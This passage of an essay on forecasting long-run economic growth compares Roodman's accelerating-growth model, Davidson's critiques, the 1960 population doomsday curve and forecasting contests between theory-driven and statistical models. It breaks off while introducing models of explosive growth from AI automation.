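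Holden Karnofsky, then a colleague of Roodman and Davidson, argues in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* that even if history is a series of growth modes, extrapolating from it would still show a good chance of explosive growth this century. He sees no strong reason, though, for the modes to follow a regular pattern. It is reasonable to conclude that history leaves explosive growth possible, but the argument gives much weaker support to any particular date or speed.

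### Better data over a shorter period

Modern statistics are more accurate, but they cover little more than a century. In *An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics*, Müller, Stock and Watson (2019) used more than a century of data on many countries to forecast their output over the next hundred years. Their Bayesian model starts with a range of plausible parameter values and uses the data to revise how likely each one is. It estimates all the countries together, so evidence from one can improve the forecast for another. The results suggest that some countries form groups whose incomes converge.

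This pooling narrows the forecast ranges compared with using each country's history alone, but Müller and colleagues still find very wide uncertainty a hundred years ahead. One reason is that countries share wars, recessions and new technologies. If growth in every pair of countries had a correlation of 0.3, for example, data from 100 countries would give an estimate of average growth only about as precise as data from three independent countries. Adding countries helps to show how poor economies catch up, but it doesn't provide a second record of global growth in the twentieth century.

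Ordinary uncertainty about growth rates also compounds over long periods. The statistical forecasts that Davidson reviewed centre on growth in income per person of 2% a year. If the possible averages follow a normal distribution, the middle 80% run from about 0.7% to 3.3%. Across that range, people would be between 1.8 and 13 times as rich after 80 years.

In *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth* (2018), Peter Christensen, Kenneth Gillingham and William Nordhaus asked experts for their own forecasts. Davidson used the average from their survey, 2.1% a year, for the standard story. That average is close to the statistical forecasts, but it confirms them less than it seems to, because the experts know the same modern record that those forecasts are based on.

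A century of data can rule out a strong scale effect more easily than a weak one. At 3% a year, GWP grows about 19-fold in a century. With a B of 0.55, that increase would raise the growth rate about fivefold, which would be obvious. With a B of 0.05, growth would rise only from 3% to about 3.5%, and wars, depressions and recoveries could hide the change. But acceleration that weak would take more than five centuries to produce an explosion.

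Modern data are much less informative about the risk of a sudden jump. Suppose a jump has the same chance of starting in the leading economies every year, and none has started in 120 years. At 2.5% a year, there would still be about a 5% probability of seeing no jump in that time, so by the usual statistical standard the record rules out only higher rates. Yet a 2.5% annual chance implies about an 85% chance of a jump by 2100. An expert who thinks the true annual chance is far lower may well be right, but has to justify that with a view about what could cause a jump.

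## How growth models have fared against history

The growth record is too short to prove a model right, but it can still expose a bad forecast.

### The population forecast of 1960

The half-joking forecast of infinite population on Friday 13 November 2026 came from von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*. In early October 2026 that date is still five weeks away, but the forecast failed decades ago. They had fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ:

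population = 179 billion / (years left until late 2026)^0.99

This is the accelerating growth equation with a B of about 1. The curve typically missed the estimates by only 7%.

The fitted date was mid-November 2026, give or take 5.5 years. The paper predicted an infinite population only if growth continued as it had for two millennia, but the Science News headline *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (1960) omitted that condition. November 13 was also von Foerster's birthday, according to UIAA's *Ingenious* (2020), his university's alumni magazine. Von Foerster and his colleagues wanted people to cut the birth rate by about half, to slightly more than two children per family.

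The table compares their curve with the population figures that Roodman compiled.

| Year | Curve (billions) | Actual (billions) | Actual compared with curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 9% above |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 13% above |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 12% above |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 5% above |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 12% below |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 6.9 | 37% below |
| 2019 | 23.2 | 7.6 | 67% below |

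Until about 1993, the world had more people than the curve predicted. Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* also found that population was above the curve at the halfway point, which it put in 1994. For early October 2026, the curve predicts about 1.7 trillion people, roughly 200 times the actual population.

The failure showed in growth rates much earlier than in totals. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, as Roodman notes, when the curve's rate was only 1.7%. By about 1975, actual growth had fallen below the curve's rate, which was still rising. Total population stayed above the curve for almost two more decades only because it had grown so fast before then.

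Von Foerster and colleagues also claimed that, using the population evidence of their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. These margins are measured from the date estimated in 1960, not from an observed event. They suggest that population had followed roughly the same curve for a thousand years, but the curve stopped fitting soon afterwards.

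World fertility roughly halved, though without the global control mechanism the paper proposed. The equation may still describe earlier centuries well, but its close fit to two thousand years of data did not show that it would fail within about fifteen years.

### Roodman's check of each step

Roodman's model predicts a range of outcomes for every step, so he could test those ranges as well as how closely the model's curve fits the data. He calculated each GWP figure's percentile in the range the model predicts from the previous figure. If the model is right, these percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 100, and one percentile should not help predict the next.

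This is a stricter test than comparing history with the band of simulations that starts in 10,000 BCE. A path that begins near the middle of that band tends to stay there, so 36 figures near the middle can't be counted as independent successes.

The table shows how often chance alone would produce results at least as bad as the ones Roodman found, if his model were right.

| Start of data | Data after 1950 | Steps | Percentiles this uneven | Neighbouring steps this closely related |
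|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million BCE | Annual | 100 | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 million BCE | Ten-yearly | 38 | 49% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 BCE | Annual | 97 | 0.5% | Under 0.1% |
| 10,000 BCE (preferred) | Ten-yearly | 35 | 49% | 0.7% |

All four samples fail the test of independence. The two with annual data also have uneven percentiles, probably because recent growth has been steady. In the annual fit that starts in 10,000 BCE, the typical yearly shock rises from about 2.6 percentage points in 1950 to 4.6 in 2019. Actual growth over those years had a standard deviation of only about 1.4 points, so too many years landed near the middle of the predicted range.

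The ten-yearly samples pass the evenness test, but Roodman warns that this may only be because they are small. With 35 steps, the test usually detects a problem only if the share of figures below some percentile is wrong by about 23 percentage points. For example, 70% of outcomes could fall below a model's median and the model could still pass. Roodman also fitted the model to the same figures he tested it on, which made it easier to pass.

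### Refitting with earlier data only

To remove that advantage, Roodman repeated the exercise as if he were forecasting at the time. He fitted the model to the data up to 1700, simulated many paths from 1700 to 1820, and checked where the real 1820 figure fell among them. He did the same for each of the 14 figures from 1600 to 2019, using only earlier data.

GWP in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulated paths. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th, even though the data used to fit the model by then included part of the industrial revolution. If the percentiles were random, three in a row above the 90th would occur among 14 figures only about 1% of the time. This is good evidence that nineteenth-century growth departed from the earlier pattern, as Garfinkel's account of a one-off transition predicts.

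The errors later changed direction. Roodman describes the figures since 1960 as low in his paper, and he singles out the four since 1990 in a companion essay. The next table shows the median growth that his preferred fit, which includes all the data, predicts from each starting figure.

| Period | Predicted growth over the period | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–1970 | 23% | 64% |
| 1970–1980 | 32% | 46% |
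| 1980–1990 | 42% | 35% |
| 1990–2000 | 52% | 36% |
| 2000–2010 | 66% | 46% |
| 2010–2019 | 77% | 37% |

None of these errors is extreme on its own, because the model predicts a wide range, but it gets the trend wrong. Predicted growth rises every decade, while actual growth was highest in the 1960s. The model underestimates the post-war boom and consistently overestimates growth after 1980.

New data have also kept pushing back the predicted date of the explosion. Extending the end of the series from 2000 to 2019 moved the median date from 2031 to 2047, so the explosion was only three years closer after nineteen years.

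Constant-growth forecasts have a poor record too. In the next table, the constant-growth forecast from 1913 assumes the average growth rate since 1820 continues, and the one from 1980 assumes the same of the average rate since 1950. All amounts are forecasts of GWP in 2019, in trillions of 1990 dollars.

| Starting year | Constant growth | Median from Roodman's preferred fit | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
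| 1913 | 12 | 16 | 74 |
| 1980 | 112 | 160 | 74 |

Constant growth and Roodman's equation both gave projections that were far too low when started from 1913 and too high when started from 1980. Constant growth was closer from 1980, even though Roodman's equation used parameters estimated with later data. These errors are a reason to distrust any single curve projected over a century, including one that simply continues recent growth.

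### Starting from the growth that actually happened

Davidson examined a related weakness, the equation's starting growth rate of 7% for 2020. The main problem is that world output had grown by only about 3.5% a year over the previous twenty years, by Davidson's figure. Output also shrank in 2020 because of the pandemic, but one bad year is weak evidence against a model with such large yearly shocks.

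He therefore made the model start from lower growth rates and recalculated when growth would reach 30%. A simple formula explains most of the change. Without shocks or depreciation, the number of years needed is

(1 / B) × (1 / starting growth rate − 1 / 0.30)

The table applies this formula with Roodman's preferred B and compares the results with Davidson's simulations.

| Growth in 2020 | Doublings needed to reach 30% | Date from the formula | Davidson's median date |
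|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 2.1 | 2040 | 2043 |
| 3.5% | 3.1 | 2066 | About 2075 |
| 2% | 3.9 | 2105 | 2110 or later |

Starting at 7% growth skips the slowest part of the acceleration. From 2%, the growth rate must double almost twice to reach 7%, and those doublings take much longer than the later ones. For the 2% case, Davidson got a date of 2110 when he multiplied every growth rate in the model by two-sevenths, and dates between 2120 and 2140 with his growth multiplier variant.

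The 2% figure is close to the growth of income per person in the leading economies, so it leaves out population growth and catch-up by poorer countries. For a forecast of GWP, 3.5% is the better starting point, so 2075 is the more useful of the revised dates. Davidson did not claim that his adjustments improved the model, since they would overcorrect if recent growth had been slow only by chance.

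In Roodman's own test, periods of slow growth tended to follow other periods of slow growth. This supports lowering the starting rate, but does not establish how long the slowdown will last.

### The poor fit to French incomes

Forecasts of steady growth rely mainly on income per person in the leading economies, so Roodman also fitted his equation to French data. He chose France because it was fairly close to the economic frontier in both Roman and modern times and has unusually good records. From 1280, the series draws on wages and prices in sources such as the accounts for work on Chartres Cathedral.

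French income per person rose only 7% between 1500 and 1820, then more than twentyfold by 2019. One smooth equation has difficulty producing both the slow growth and the later surge. The fitted B is 0.95, with a large standard error of 0.26, and the median path simulated from 10,000 BCE explodes in about 6700 BCE. At the 2019 income level, the fit implies growth of about 3% a year, but French incomes grew an average of 0.8% a year from 2010 to 2019.

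Yet the fit comfortably passes the evenness test, based on only 21 steps, and only just fails the independence test, at 4.7%. From these two results alone, a forecaster might think the equation describes French incomes better than it describes GWP. The absurd explosion date is a more useful warning here than either test.

The result is less damaging to the GWP model than it looks, because the equation was never well suited to income per person. But it means his GWP forecast has little support from the series economists measure best.

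### Testing the theories

Theory-driven models rarely predict a distribution of outcomes, so we usually can't calculate percentiles for them as Roodman did. But some make claims that we can test against data.

In 1995, Charles Jones tested a prediction of models like Romer's, in which the growth rate is proportional to the number of researchers. The number of American scientists and engineers in research had risen about fivefold between 1950 and the late 1980s. If the models were right, growth should have risen from 2% a year to about 10%. Instead, it stayed roughly the same or fell.

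The test was decisive because the prediction missed what happened by more than errors in counting researchers could plausibly explain.

Jones's model, in which ideas get harder to find, fits these facts because he designed it to. The original data are therefore strong evidence against Romer's equation but only weak evidence for Jones's model. The years since 1995 are better evidence for it, because in Davidson's longer record research effort kept growing but income growth did not speed up. However, they do not rule out models in which research spreads across more products.

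Kremer tested the other side of the theory, that larger populations make faster technical progress. He compared five regions that rising seas separated at the end of the last ice age: Eurasia with Africa, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania, and Flinders Island, which lies between Tasmania and the Australian mainland. They had little or no contact until Europeans began to cross the oceans around 1500. If the theory is right, the larger regions should have been more advanced by then.

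The five regions ranked in the same order by technology as by size. Eurasia had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, which had farming and cities. Australians lived by hunting and gathering, Tasmanians had fewer kinds of tools than Australians, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. If size had no effect and every ranking were equally likely, there would be a 1 in 120 chance of the two rankings matching.

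This comparison is valuable evidence because it provides several partly separate histories instead of one world total. But larger landmasses also have more plants and animals that people might domesticate, so the regions differed in more than size. Treating Eurasia and Africa as one region is questionable too. Roodman cites Jared Diamond's argument that ecological barriers long isolated sub-Saharan Africa from Eurasia. The comparison also covers a period when extra output supported more people, so it supports Kremer's explanation of the past but doesn't show how fast growth will be when extra output does little to increase population.

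### Matching known history and predicting it

Jones's 2001 model is more ambitious, covering population and income from 25,000 BCE. It reproduces thousands of years of near-stagnant incomes, the take-off and the later fall in population growth. But Jones knew this history when he chose the fertility equation and tuned a central parameter. He also found that a rise in the share of output paid to inventors was arguably the most important factor in the take-off, but his model takes that rise as an input rather than explaining it.

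Philosophers of science distinguish accommodation, which is fitting a theory to facts already known, from prediction, which is deriving a result before knowing it. Accommodation is usually weaker evidence because a modeller who knows the answer can keep changing the equations until they produce it, even if they describe the wrong causes.

A correct forecast can be much stronger evidence for a theory than a match to known history. Suppose a theory of fertility has a 50% chance of being right. Its author already knows that fertility fell, and could build a model that matches the fall 95% of the time if the theory were right and 90% of the time if it were wrong. The match raises the chance that the theory is right to only 51%. Suppose instead that the author has to forecast whether fertility will fall. If a right theory would forecast the fall 60% of the time and a wrong one 10% of the time,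 a correct forecast raises the chance to 86%.

The strength of a historical test depends on how freely the modeller could adjust the theory, as well as on whether the theory came before the facts were known. Astronomers knew about the unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit decades before Einstein published general relativity. The drift was still strong evidence for his theory, because the equations gave the right value without any number that he could adjust to match it. Kremer's regional comparison is an intermediate case. Historians already knew which regions were more advanced, but he did not use that ranking to set his model's parameters.

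Growth models' treatment of fertility is closer to pure accommodation, or fitting what is already known. Ronald Lee's 1988 model, Jones's, and Galor and Weil's all came out after fertility had begun to fall worldwide. Each produces the decline by a different mechanism (in Lee's, the level of technology), so reproducing it does little to show which model is right. Roodman concedes that richer models such as Galor and Weil's can better explain both the industrial revolution and the steady growth of recent decades. He found by testing his own model that it fails to explain either well, whereas the richer models avoid these failures partly because the economists who built them already knew the history.

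Semi-endogenous models predict that income growth will slow along with population growth. This prediction is a fairer test of the models because its outcome was still unknown when Jones published in 1995. Davidson noted in 2021 that growth in the leading economies seemed, if anything, to be slowing. That fits the prediction, but an ordinary productivity slump could look the same for a decade or two.

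## Forecasting contests and controlled tests in other fields

Nobody can check a forecast of growth to 2100 for another 74 years, but economists who forecast next year's inflation can soon check their results, and they can make a new forecast every quarter. This has let them compare models built on economic theory with purely statistical ones. Ecologists have also compared the two kinds on data they simulated themselves, so they knew the true model.

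### Models for the next few quarters

Most of the statistical models in these contests are versions of the vector autoregression (VAR) that Sims proposed, which predicts each variable from the recent values of all of them. A VAR of output growth, inflation and the interest rate that uses the last two quarters has seven numbers to estimate in each equation, or 21 in total. With seven variables the total rises to 105, which is a lot to estimate from 20 years of quarterly data. A Bayesian VAR reduces this problem by starting from a simple default, such as no change in any variable, and moving away from it only as far as the data justify. An autoregression (AR) predicts a variable only from its own past values. The simplest benchmark, the random walk, always forecasts no change.

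The theory-driven models are dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models. In a typical one, households decide how much to work, spend and save, firms set prices and invest, and the central bank adjusts interest rates in response to inflation and output. These decisions depend on what people expect to happen, and random shocks, such as shocks to productivity, keep disturbing the economy. A DSGE model therefore has both structural and stochastic detail. Its theory also limits the number of free parameters, because one parameter, such as how often firms change their prices, affects many of the relations between variables.

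### How theory became competitive

*Shocks and Frictions in US Business Cycles* (Smets and Wouters, 2007) helped to change economists' view that models of this type were too simple for practical forecasting. Its model of the American economy uses seven data series and seven kinds of shock. Smets and Wouters fitted it to data from 1966 to 1989, then forecast the years 1990 to 2004, updating the parameters as they went.

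The table shows how much smaller the typical error (root mean squared error) was than that of a simple VAR. A negative number means the error was larger.

| Quarters ahead | GDP: DSGE | GDP: Bayesian VAR | Inflation: DSGE | Inflation: Bayesian VAR | Interest rate: DSGE | Interest rate: Bayesian VAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 2% | 2% | 14% | −8% | −1% |
| 4 | 20% | −7% | 46% | 31% | 2% | −13% |
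| 8 | 23% | −16% | 68% | 33% | 28% | −13% |
| 12 | 32% | −16% | 74% | 38% | 40% | −14% |

The DSGE model's advantage grows with the horizon, but the results for 12 quarters rest on little independent evidence, because the test period contains only five separate three-year periods. They therefore give only weak support for preferring theory in forecasts of several decades.

The model also assumes a constant growth trend, which Smets and Wouters estimated at about 0.43% a quarter. Giacomini points out that DSGE models may do relatively well at longer horizons because of such trend assumptions rather than the rest of the theory. The main dispute in a forecast to 2100 is whether the trend stays constant, and a model that assumes it does can't settle that.

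Smets and Wouters also tested which parts of their theory the data supported. They weakened one part at a time, re-estimated the rest and recorded the change in the log marginal likelihood. This measures how probable the data are under the model, averaged over the parameter values that seemed plausible beforehand. Accurate predictions one quarter ahead raise the score, and flexibility that the data do not need lowers it.

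| Part of the theory they weakened | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Cost of changing the pace of investment | −161 |
| Prices that firms change only occasionally | −52 |
| Wages that change only occasionally | −50 |
| Consumers' habits | −36 |
| Firms' fixed costs | −26 |
| Automatic wage rises in line with past inflation | −4 |
| Variable use of machinery | −1 |
| Automatic price rises in line with past inflation | +5 |

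Some details made a large difference, others made almost none, and removing automatic price rises improved the score. Matthes and Wang (2011), in *The Real Predictive Ability of New Keynesian Models*, separately compared models with and without slow-moving prices and wages and found that some of these features helped to forecast variables such as output.

A feature can raise a model's score without describing the economy correctly. Giacomini notes that economists added many of these features partly because real data change slowly. Anything that makes a model's variables change slowly can improve its forecasts. For example, including a cost of changing investment may help mainly because it makes simulated investment smoother.

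### Simpler opponents

Smets and Wouters built their model to fit data up to 2004, so the years they forecast were not a fully independent test of it. They also compared it only with VARs that included all seven variables. Gürkaynak, Kısacıkoğlu and Rossi (2013), in *Do DSGE Models Forecast More Accurately Out-of-Sample than VAR Models?*, compared it with simpler models as well. They used the figures available to forecasters at the time, before later revisions, and estimated each model on the most recent 20 years of data. Their forecasts cover 1992 to 2007.

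The next table sets the Smets–Wouters model's typical error to 1, so a number below 1 means the other model was more accurate. The small VAR has three variables and the Bayesian VAR has seven.

| Forecast | Quarters ahead | AR | Random walk | Small VAR | Bayesian VAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output growth | 1 | 0.94 | 1.06 | 1.09 | 1.50 |
| Output growth | 4 | 1.15 | 1.43 | 1.46 | 1.31 |
| Output growth | 8 | 1.06 | 1.45 | 1.59 | 1.11 |
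| Inflation | 1 | 1.06 | 1.06 | 1.12 | 2.66 |
| Inflation | 4 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1.09 | 1.80 |
| Inflation | 8 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 1.37 | 1.56 |
| Interest rate | 1 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 1.15 | 8.99 |
| Interest rate | 4 | 1.13 | 0.98 | 1.01 | 2.68 |
| Interest rate | 8 | 1.22 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.72 |

The Bayesian VAR was the least accurate model in seven of the nine rows, so beating it was a weak test of theory. For inflation four and eight quarters ahead, the AR was clearly more accurate than the DSGE model. For output growth, the variable closest to GWP, the DSGE model was more accurate than the AR at longer horizons, but the difference was small and could be due to chance.

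None of the models forecast very well in absolute terms. With few exceptions, correcting for regular patterns in the models' errors could have improved their predictions of output growth and inflation. The economy was also unusually calm, and much of the remaining variation may have been impossible to predict. The DSGE model's inflation forecasts got worse relative to the other models' towards the end of the period. Gürkaynak and colleagues suggest that this may be because those years came after the model was designed, though there are too few such years to be sure.

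The ranking also depended on how much history the models used. When Gürkaynak and colleagues estimated them on all the data available at each date instead of the latest 20 years, the AR's relative error for inflation eight quarters ahead rose from 0.88 to 1.55. They describe the two sets of results as broadly similar, but the most accurate model for inflation changed.

The two sets of results in that comparison may differ in more than the length of history used. A random walk has no parameters to estimate, so its error should be the same in both sets, but for inflation four quarters ahead it is about 30% larger in the results that use all the data.

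### The same data with and without theory

A fair test of whether theory improves a model's predictions would keep everything else the same. *Explicit Mechanistic Operators in Predictive Virtual Cells* proposes such a test for models that predict how cells respond to drugs. It would compare a model with built-in biochemical rules to one without them. Both models would have the same size, training data, tuning and amount of computing. If the model with the rules predicts new data better, the rules are the likely reason.

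In macroeconomics, *Evaluating point and density forecasts of DSGE models* (Wolters, 2013) similarly compares four DSGE models with Bayesian VARs that used the same data series. Wolters made forecasts for 123 meetings of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee between 1984 and 2000, up to five quarters ahead. Many of these forecasts overlap, so they provide much less evidence than 123 independent trials would.

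The table shows the errors four quarters ahead. The typical error of the Federal Reserve staff's own forecasts equals 1.

| DSGE model | Data series | Output growth: DSGE | Output growth: Bayesian VAR | Inflation: DSGE | Inflation: Bayesian VAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, forward-looking | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.24 | 1.59 |
| Small, partly backward-looking | 3 | 1.05 | 1.00 | 1.74 | 1.59 |
| Smets–Wouters | 7 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 1.25 | 1.57 |
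| Federal Reserve | 11 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 1.43 | 1.38 |

Wolters concludes that theory did not consistently improve or harm accuracy. He counts this in theory's favour, because a DSGE model also provides an economic explanation of its forecast. But that explanation may be wrong. The two small models explain the same three series differently, and one's inflation error was 40% larger than the other's. Their estimation methods also differed, which may account for part of that gap.

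More data could provide some of the same gain in accuracy as theory. Wolters built another Bayesian VAR from all the series in his dataset, an average of 67. Its relative error for inflation four quarters ahead was 1.31, compared with 1.57 for the version with seven series and 1.25 for the Smets–Wouters model.

Better information about the present helped too. Official data arrive late, so each model normally has to estimate the current quarter before it can forecast the next. When Wolters gave the Smets–Wouters model the staff's estimate of the current quarter, its relative error for inflation one quarter ahead fell from 1.42 to 1.12. Output growth forecasts hardly improved, because growth in one quarter is a poor predictor of growth in the next. Growth in Roodman's series is more persistent over longer periods, so an accurate starting rate may help a long-run forecast more.

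Wolters also checked the range of outcomes that each of the four DSGE models predicted, and found all of the ranges too wide. This is probably partly because the models were estimated on data from the volatile early 1980s and then used to forecast a calmer period. He also suggests a cause in the theory itself. If a model's equations fit the data badly, estimation attributes the mismatch to large shocks, and the model then predicts equally large shocks in future. The shocks in Roodman's diffusion have the same weakness.

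More realistic randomness can improve the central forecast as well as the range around it. Giacomini and Rossi (2014), in *Forecasting in Nonstationary Environments*, review a test of a VAR for inflation, unemployment and the interest rate. The version that let the typical size of the shocks change over time forecast more accurately than versions with fixed coefficients. This is direct evidence for one kind of stochastic detail, though only over short horizons.

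### Which theories helped

Giacomini's review also covers more limited uses of theory. Economists have often used it just to choose which variables to forecast with. A common choice for inflation is the Phillips curve, which links inflation to how busy the economy is, but surveys of forecasters predict inflation better than these models do. Purchasing power parity, the idea that exchange rates move to equalise prices between countries, has shown no ability to predict exchange rates. Some other theories of exchange rates have had success over short horizons, but the relations they depend on are unstable.

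Exchange rates are hard to forecast more accurately than a random walk does, but this need not count against theory. Efficient-market theory implies that the next change is hard to predict if traders already use all available information. One of Giacomini's reviewers suggested that the random walk's success could be seen as a victory for that theory. A theory can sometimes help a forecaster by explaining why a more elaborate forecast won't work.

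Theory has been more useful for describing how the parts of a total fit together. Forecasting the parts separately has improved some predictions of US and euro-area prices and of US GDP. Allowing for links between neighbouring regions has improved forecasts of Chinese output growth and US employment. The results vary, but these methods use relations that are true by definition or easy to observe.

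A forecaster can split GWP in the same way, into population and average income. This may not improve the forecast, because errors in the two parts may add up.

Economic theory can also rule out implausible combinations of forecasts. Giacomini and Giuseppe Ragusa took a Bayesian VAR of 22 variables and adjusted its predicted probabilities just enough to satisfy a standard equation for how households choose between spending now and saving. The adjustment improved these probabilities over 1980 to 2009, as well as the model's central forecasts of asset returns.

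Economists have often claimed that theory improves forecasts more at long horizons, especially theory about variables that cannot drift apart forever. For example, consumption cannot keep growing faster than income. Giacomini found some support for the claim, but the evidence is mixed and much of it comes from simulations.

A model can forecast well even if the theory behind it is wrong. In *How Good Are Out of Sample Forecasting Tests on DSGE Models*, Minford, Xu and Zhou simulated data from a widely used DSGE model and tested how often forecasting contests would expose a faulty version. They found that a badly wrong model could forecast better than an unrestricted VAR. A stricter test checked whether data simulated from a model had the same statistical patterns as the real data. Models that passed this test almost always beat the VAR too.

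### When the true model loses

Even a correct theory can produce poor forecasts. In *Model-free forecasting outperforms the correct mechanistic model for simulated and experimental data* (2013), the ecologists Perretti, Munch and Sugihara generated population data from known equations, then fitted the same equations to the data and used them to make forecasts. They also made forecasts with model-free methods, which assume no particular equation. Such methods can look for past periods that resemble the present and base their forecasts on what happened next. The model-free forecasts were more accurate.

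Hartig and Dormann replied that the fault lay in how Perretti and colleagues had fitted the true model, not in the model itself. A simple population equation shows why fitting can be difficult. Suppose that a population, measured as a fraction of its maximum, changes each generation according to

next population = 4 × population × (1 − population)

If two populations follow the same equation but start at 0.400 and 0.401, they are still almost equal after one generation, at 0.960 and 0.961. After nine generations, the first is at 0.92 and the second is at only 0.47. A method that tries to reproduce a long series from one starting value may therefore reject the correct equation because of a tiny error in the first observation. Starting again from each new observation largely avoids this problem, because the error has only one generation to grow.

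Roodman's multi-input economy is also sensitive to its starting levels. The estimation of his one-variable model is less sensitive because it predicts each GWP figure from the one before, which limits the effect of an error in any one figure. But most of the early figures are uncertain, and each is the starting point for the next prediction.

The dispute in ecology shows that a theory-driven forecast can fail because its theory is wrong or because its parameters are poorly estimated, but it does not establish that model-free methods are better. *Interpretable, non-mechanistic forecasting using empirical dynamic modeling and interactive visualization* likewise says that models of causes in general work only if the forecaster knows enough to choose the right one and set its parameters. Economists are unsure of both the right model and its parameters for long-run growth.

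Contests in disease forecasting have had mixed results. *Inference of transmission dynamics and retrospective forecast of invasive meningococcal disease* compared models of how the disease spreads with statistical models that extrapolate past cases. The transmission models were more accurate on average when forecasting one to six months ahead, partly because the statistical models' predicted ranges were too wide. But the forecasts greatly underestimated an unusual peak in February 2008.

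*Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data* used simulated epidemics to compare 14 models, including both trend-fitting and theory-driven ones. Every model was sometimes the most accurate and sometimes the least accurate at predicting hospital cases 7 or 14 days ahead. A forecaster who saw only one epidemic could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about which kind of model to trust. Growth forecasters face a similar problem because they have only one world economy to learn from.

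### Taking a model to a new setting

Most of these contests test a model in conditions similar to those it was fitted to. In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and co-authors tested what happens when the setting changes. They used experiments in which people said how much guaranteed money they would accept in place of a gamble. Each experiment had its own participants and gambles, so they could fit a model to some experiments and test it on others.

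Flexible machine-learning algorithms were more accurate when the training and test data came from the same setting, but economic models did better at predicting choices in a new setting.

An invented example suggests why. Suppose people value a 50% chance of winning $100 at $40. A simple economic model might assume that multiplying the prize by ten also multiplies the gamble's value by ten, and so predict $400 for a 50% chance of winning $1,000. An algorithm that averages the most similar cases in its data, none with a prize above $100, might predict about $40. If people are more cautious when the stakes are high and really value the larger gamble at $300, the economic model's prediction is wrong but much closer than the algorithm's.

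The economic model's advantage depends on its rule still being roughly true in the new setting. Andrews, Fudenberg and co-authors could check this because they had many settings. Roodman's equation is closer to the economic model than to a flexible algorithm, because it has only four parameters and applies one rule to economies of any size. The experiments therefore do not show that Davidson's models would do better than Roodman's. They support looking for rules that have held when conditions changed, and both men claim to have found one.

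In an epidemic, a lockdown is a change of this kind. *An algebraic formula, deep learning and a novel SEIR-type model* explains that a curve fitted during a lockdown is unlikely to stay accurate after the lockdown ends. A model of how people infect one another can allow for the change, but its many parameters are hard to estimate from case counts.

Adjusting for a change can make a forecast worse. Giacomini and Rossi explain that a model that correctly allows for a break may be less accurate than one that ignores it, because the forecaster has fewer observations from after the break. Suppose that growth averaged 3% a year for a century and then fell to a new average ten years ago, and that yearly growth typically differs from its average by two percentage points. The table shows the typical error in estimating the new average.

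| New average growth | Using only the last ten years | Using all 110 years as if nothing had changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.6 points | 0.5 points |
| 1% | 0.6 points | 1.8 points |

Ignoring the break is slightly better if it was small and much worse if it was large. A forecaster with only ten years of new data may not be able to tell how large it was. A causal theory may help by suggesting the size of the change before there is enough data to measure it. The same applies to the fall in fertility, which is recent compared with a 12,000-year record.

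### From quarters to decades

Short contests mostly test how well models predict temporary ups and downs, which matter much less over 75 years. Since 1950, world growth has typically varied by about 1.4 percentage points from year to year. If a model predicts growth of 3% a year when the true average is 2.5%, its forecast of output is 1% too high after two years, while ordinary variation typically moves output by 2%. After 75 years, the forecast is 44% too high, compared with typical variation of about 12%. A two-year contest could easily miss this error, even though it matters most over the longer period.

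Acceleration is even harder to detect. If growth starts at 2.9% and follows Roodman's equation with a scale effect of 0.55, output after two years is only about 0.1% higher than under constant growth. With ordinary yearly variation, detecting that difference reliably would take well over a thousand independent two-year trials. Yet without shocks, output in the equation becomes infinite after about 63 years.

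The forecasters in these contests also had far more data relative to how far ahead they were forecasting. Gürkaynak and colleagues used 20 years of data to forecast at most two years ahead. A forecast to 2100 based on data since 1950 extends about as far ahead as the data go back.

Conditions changed much less in these contests than they might over this century. Wolters's data end in 2000, and Gürkaynak and colleagues ended theirs before the worst of the financial crisis because the Smets–Wouters model has no housing or financial sector. That cutoff was reasonable for comparing models in normal times, but it excluded the kind of event that would best test them under new conditions. Economists later added a financial sector to such models. Wolters notes that one extended version can reproduce the fall in output, though its builders already knew about the crisis. AI able to replace human workers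 could change the economy much more than the crisis did.

Some of the practical results should still apply to growth. Simple benchmarks are hard to beat, so a growth model should outperform a constant-growth forecast before anyone relies on its extra detail. Forecasters should also test each causal assumption separately where they can, as Smets and Wouters did, because some parts of a theory may add nothing.

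The choice of data period may matter as much as the choice between theory and statistics. In the inflation contest, changing the period changed which model won. Growth forecasters must similarly choose between data from the last century and data from the last 12,000 years, but they can't repeat the forecast often enough to find out which works better.

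## The same choice in forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters face a similar choice with AI, which could change how fast the economy grows this century. By default, Davidson trusts semi-endogenous models, because extra output no longer leads to more people. He would trust superexponential models again if AI could replace human workers. An economy could then use extra output to build more computers, which would add workers, much as extra food led to more people in premodern economies.

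On this view, Roodman's curve may suggest how strongly growth could accelerate once labour can be accumulated again, but not when that will happen. Some people had reasoned that the curve puts explosive growth in the 2040s, that only advanced AI could cause it, and that advanced AI is therefore likely by then. Davidson objects that the equation assumes the link between output and workers already exists, so it can't predict when AI will restore that link. He also doubts that growth would accelerate at its historical pace, because people can copy AI systems, a digital worker may cost much more or less to run than a person costs to support, and returns to research may differ for AI.

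### Growth when AI can replace workers

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, worked out what growth models imply if AI can do any job. In their first model, capital includes AI workers, so labour does not appear separately:

output = A × K^a

A is technology, K is capital and a is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1%. Investment in research improves technology, but ideas get harder to find. Growth accelerates if

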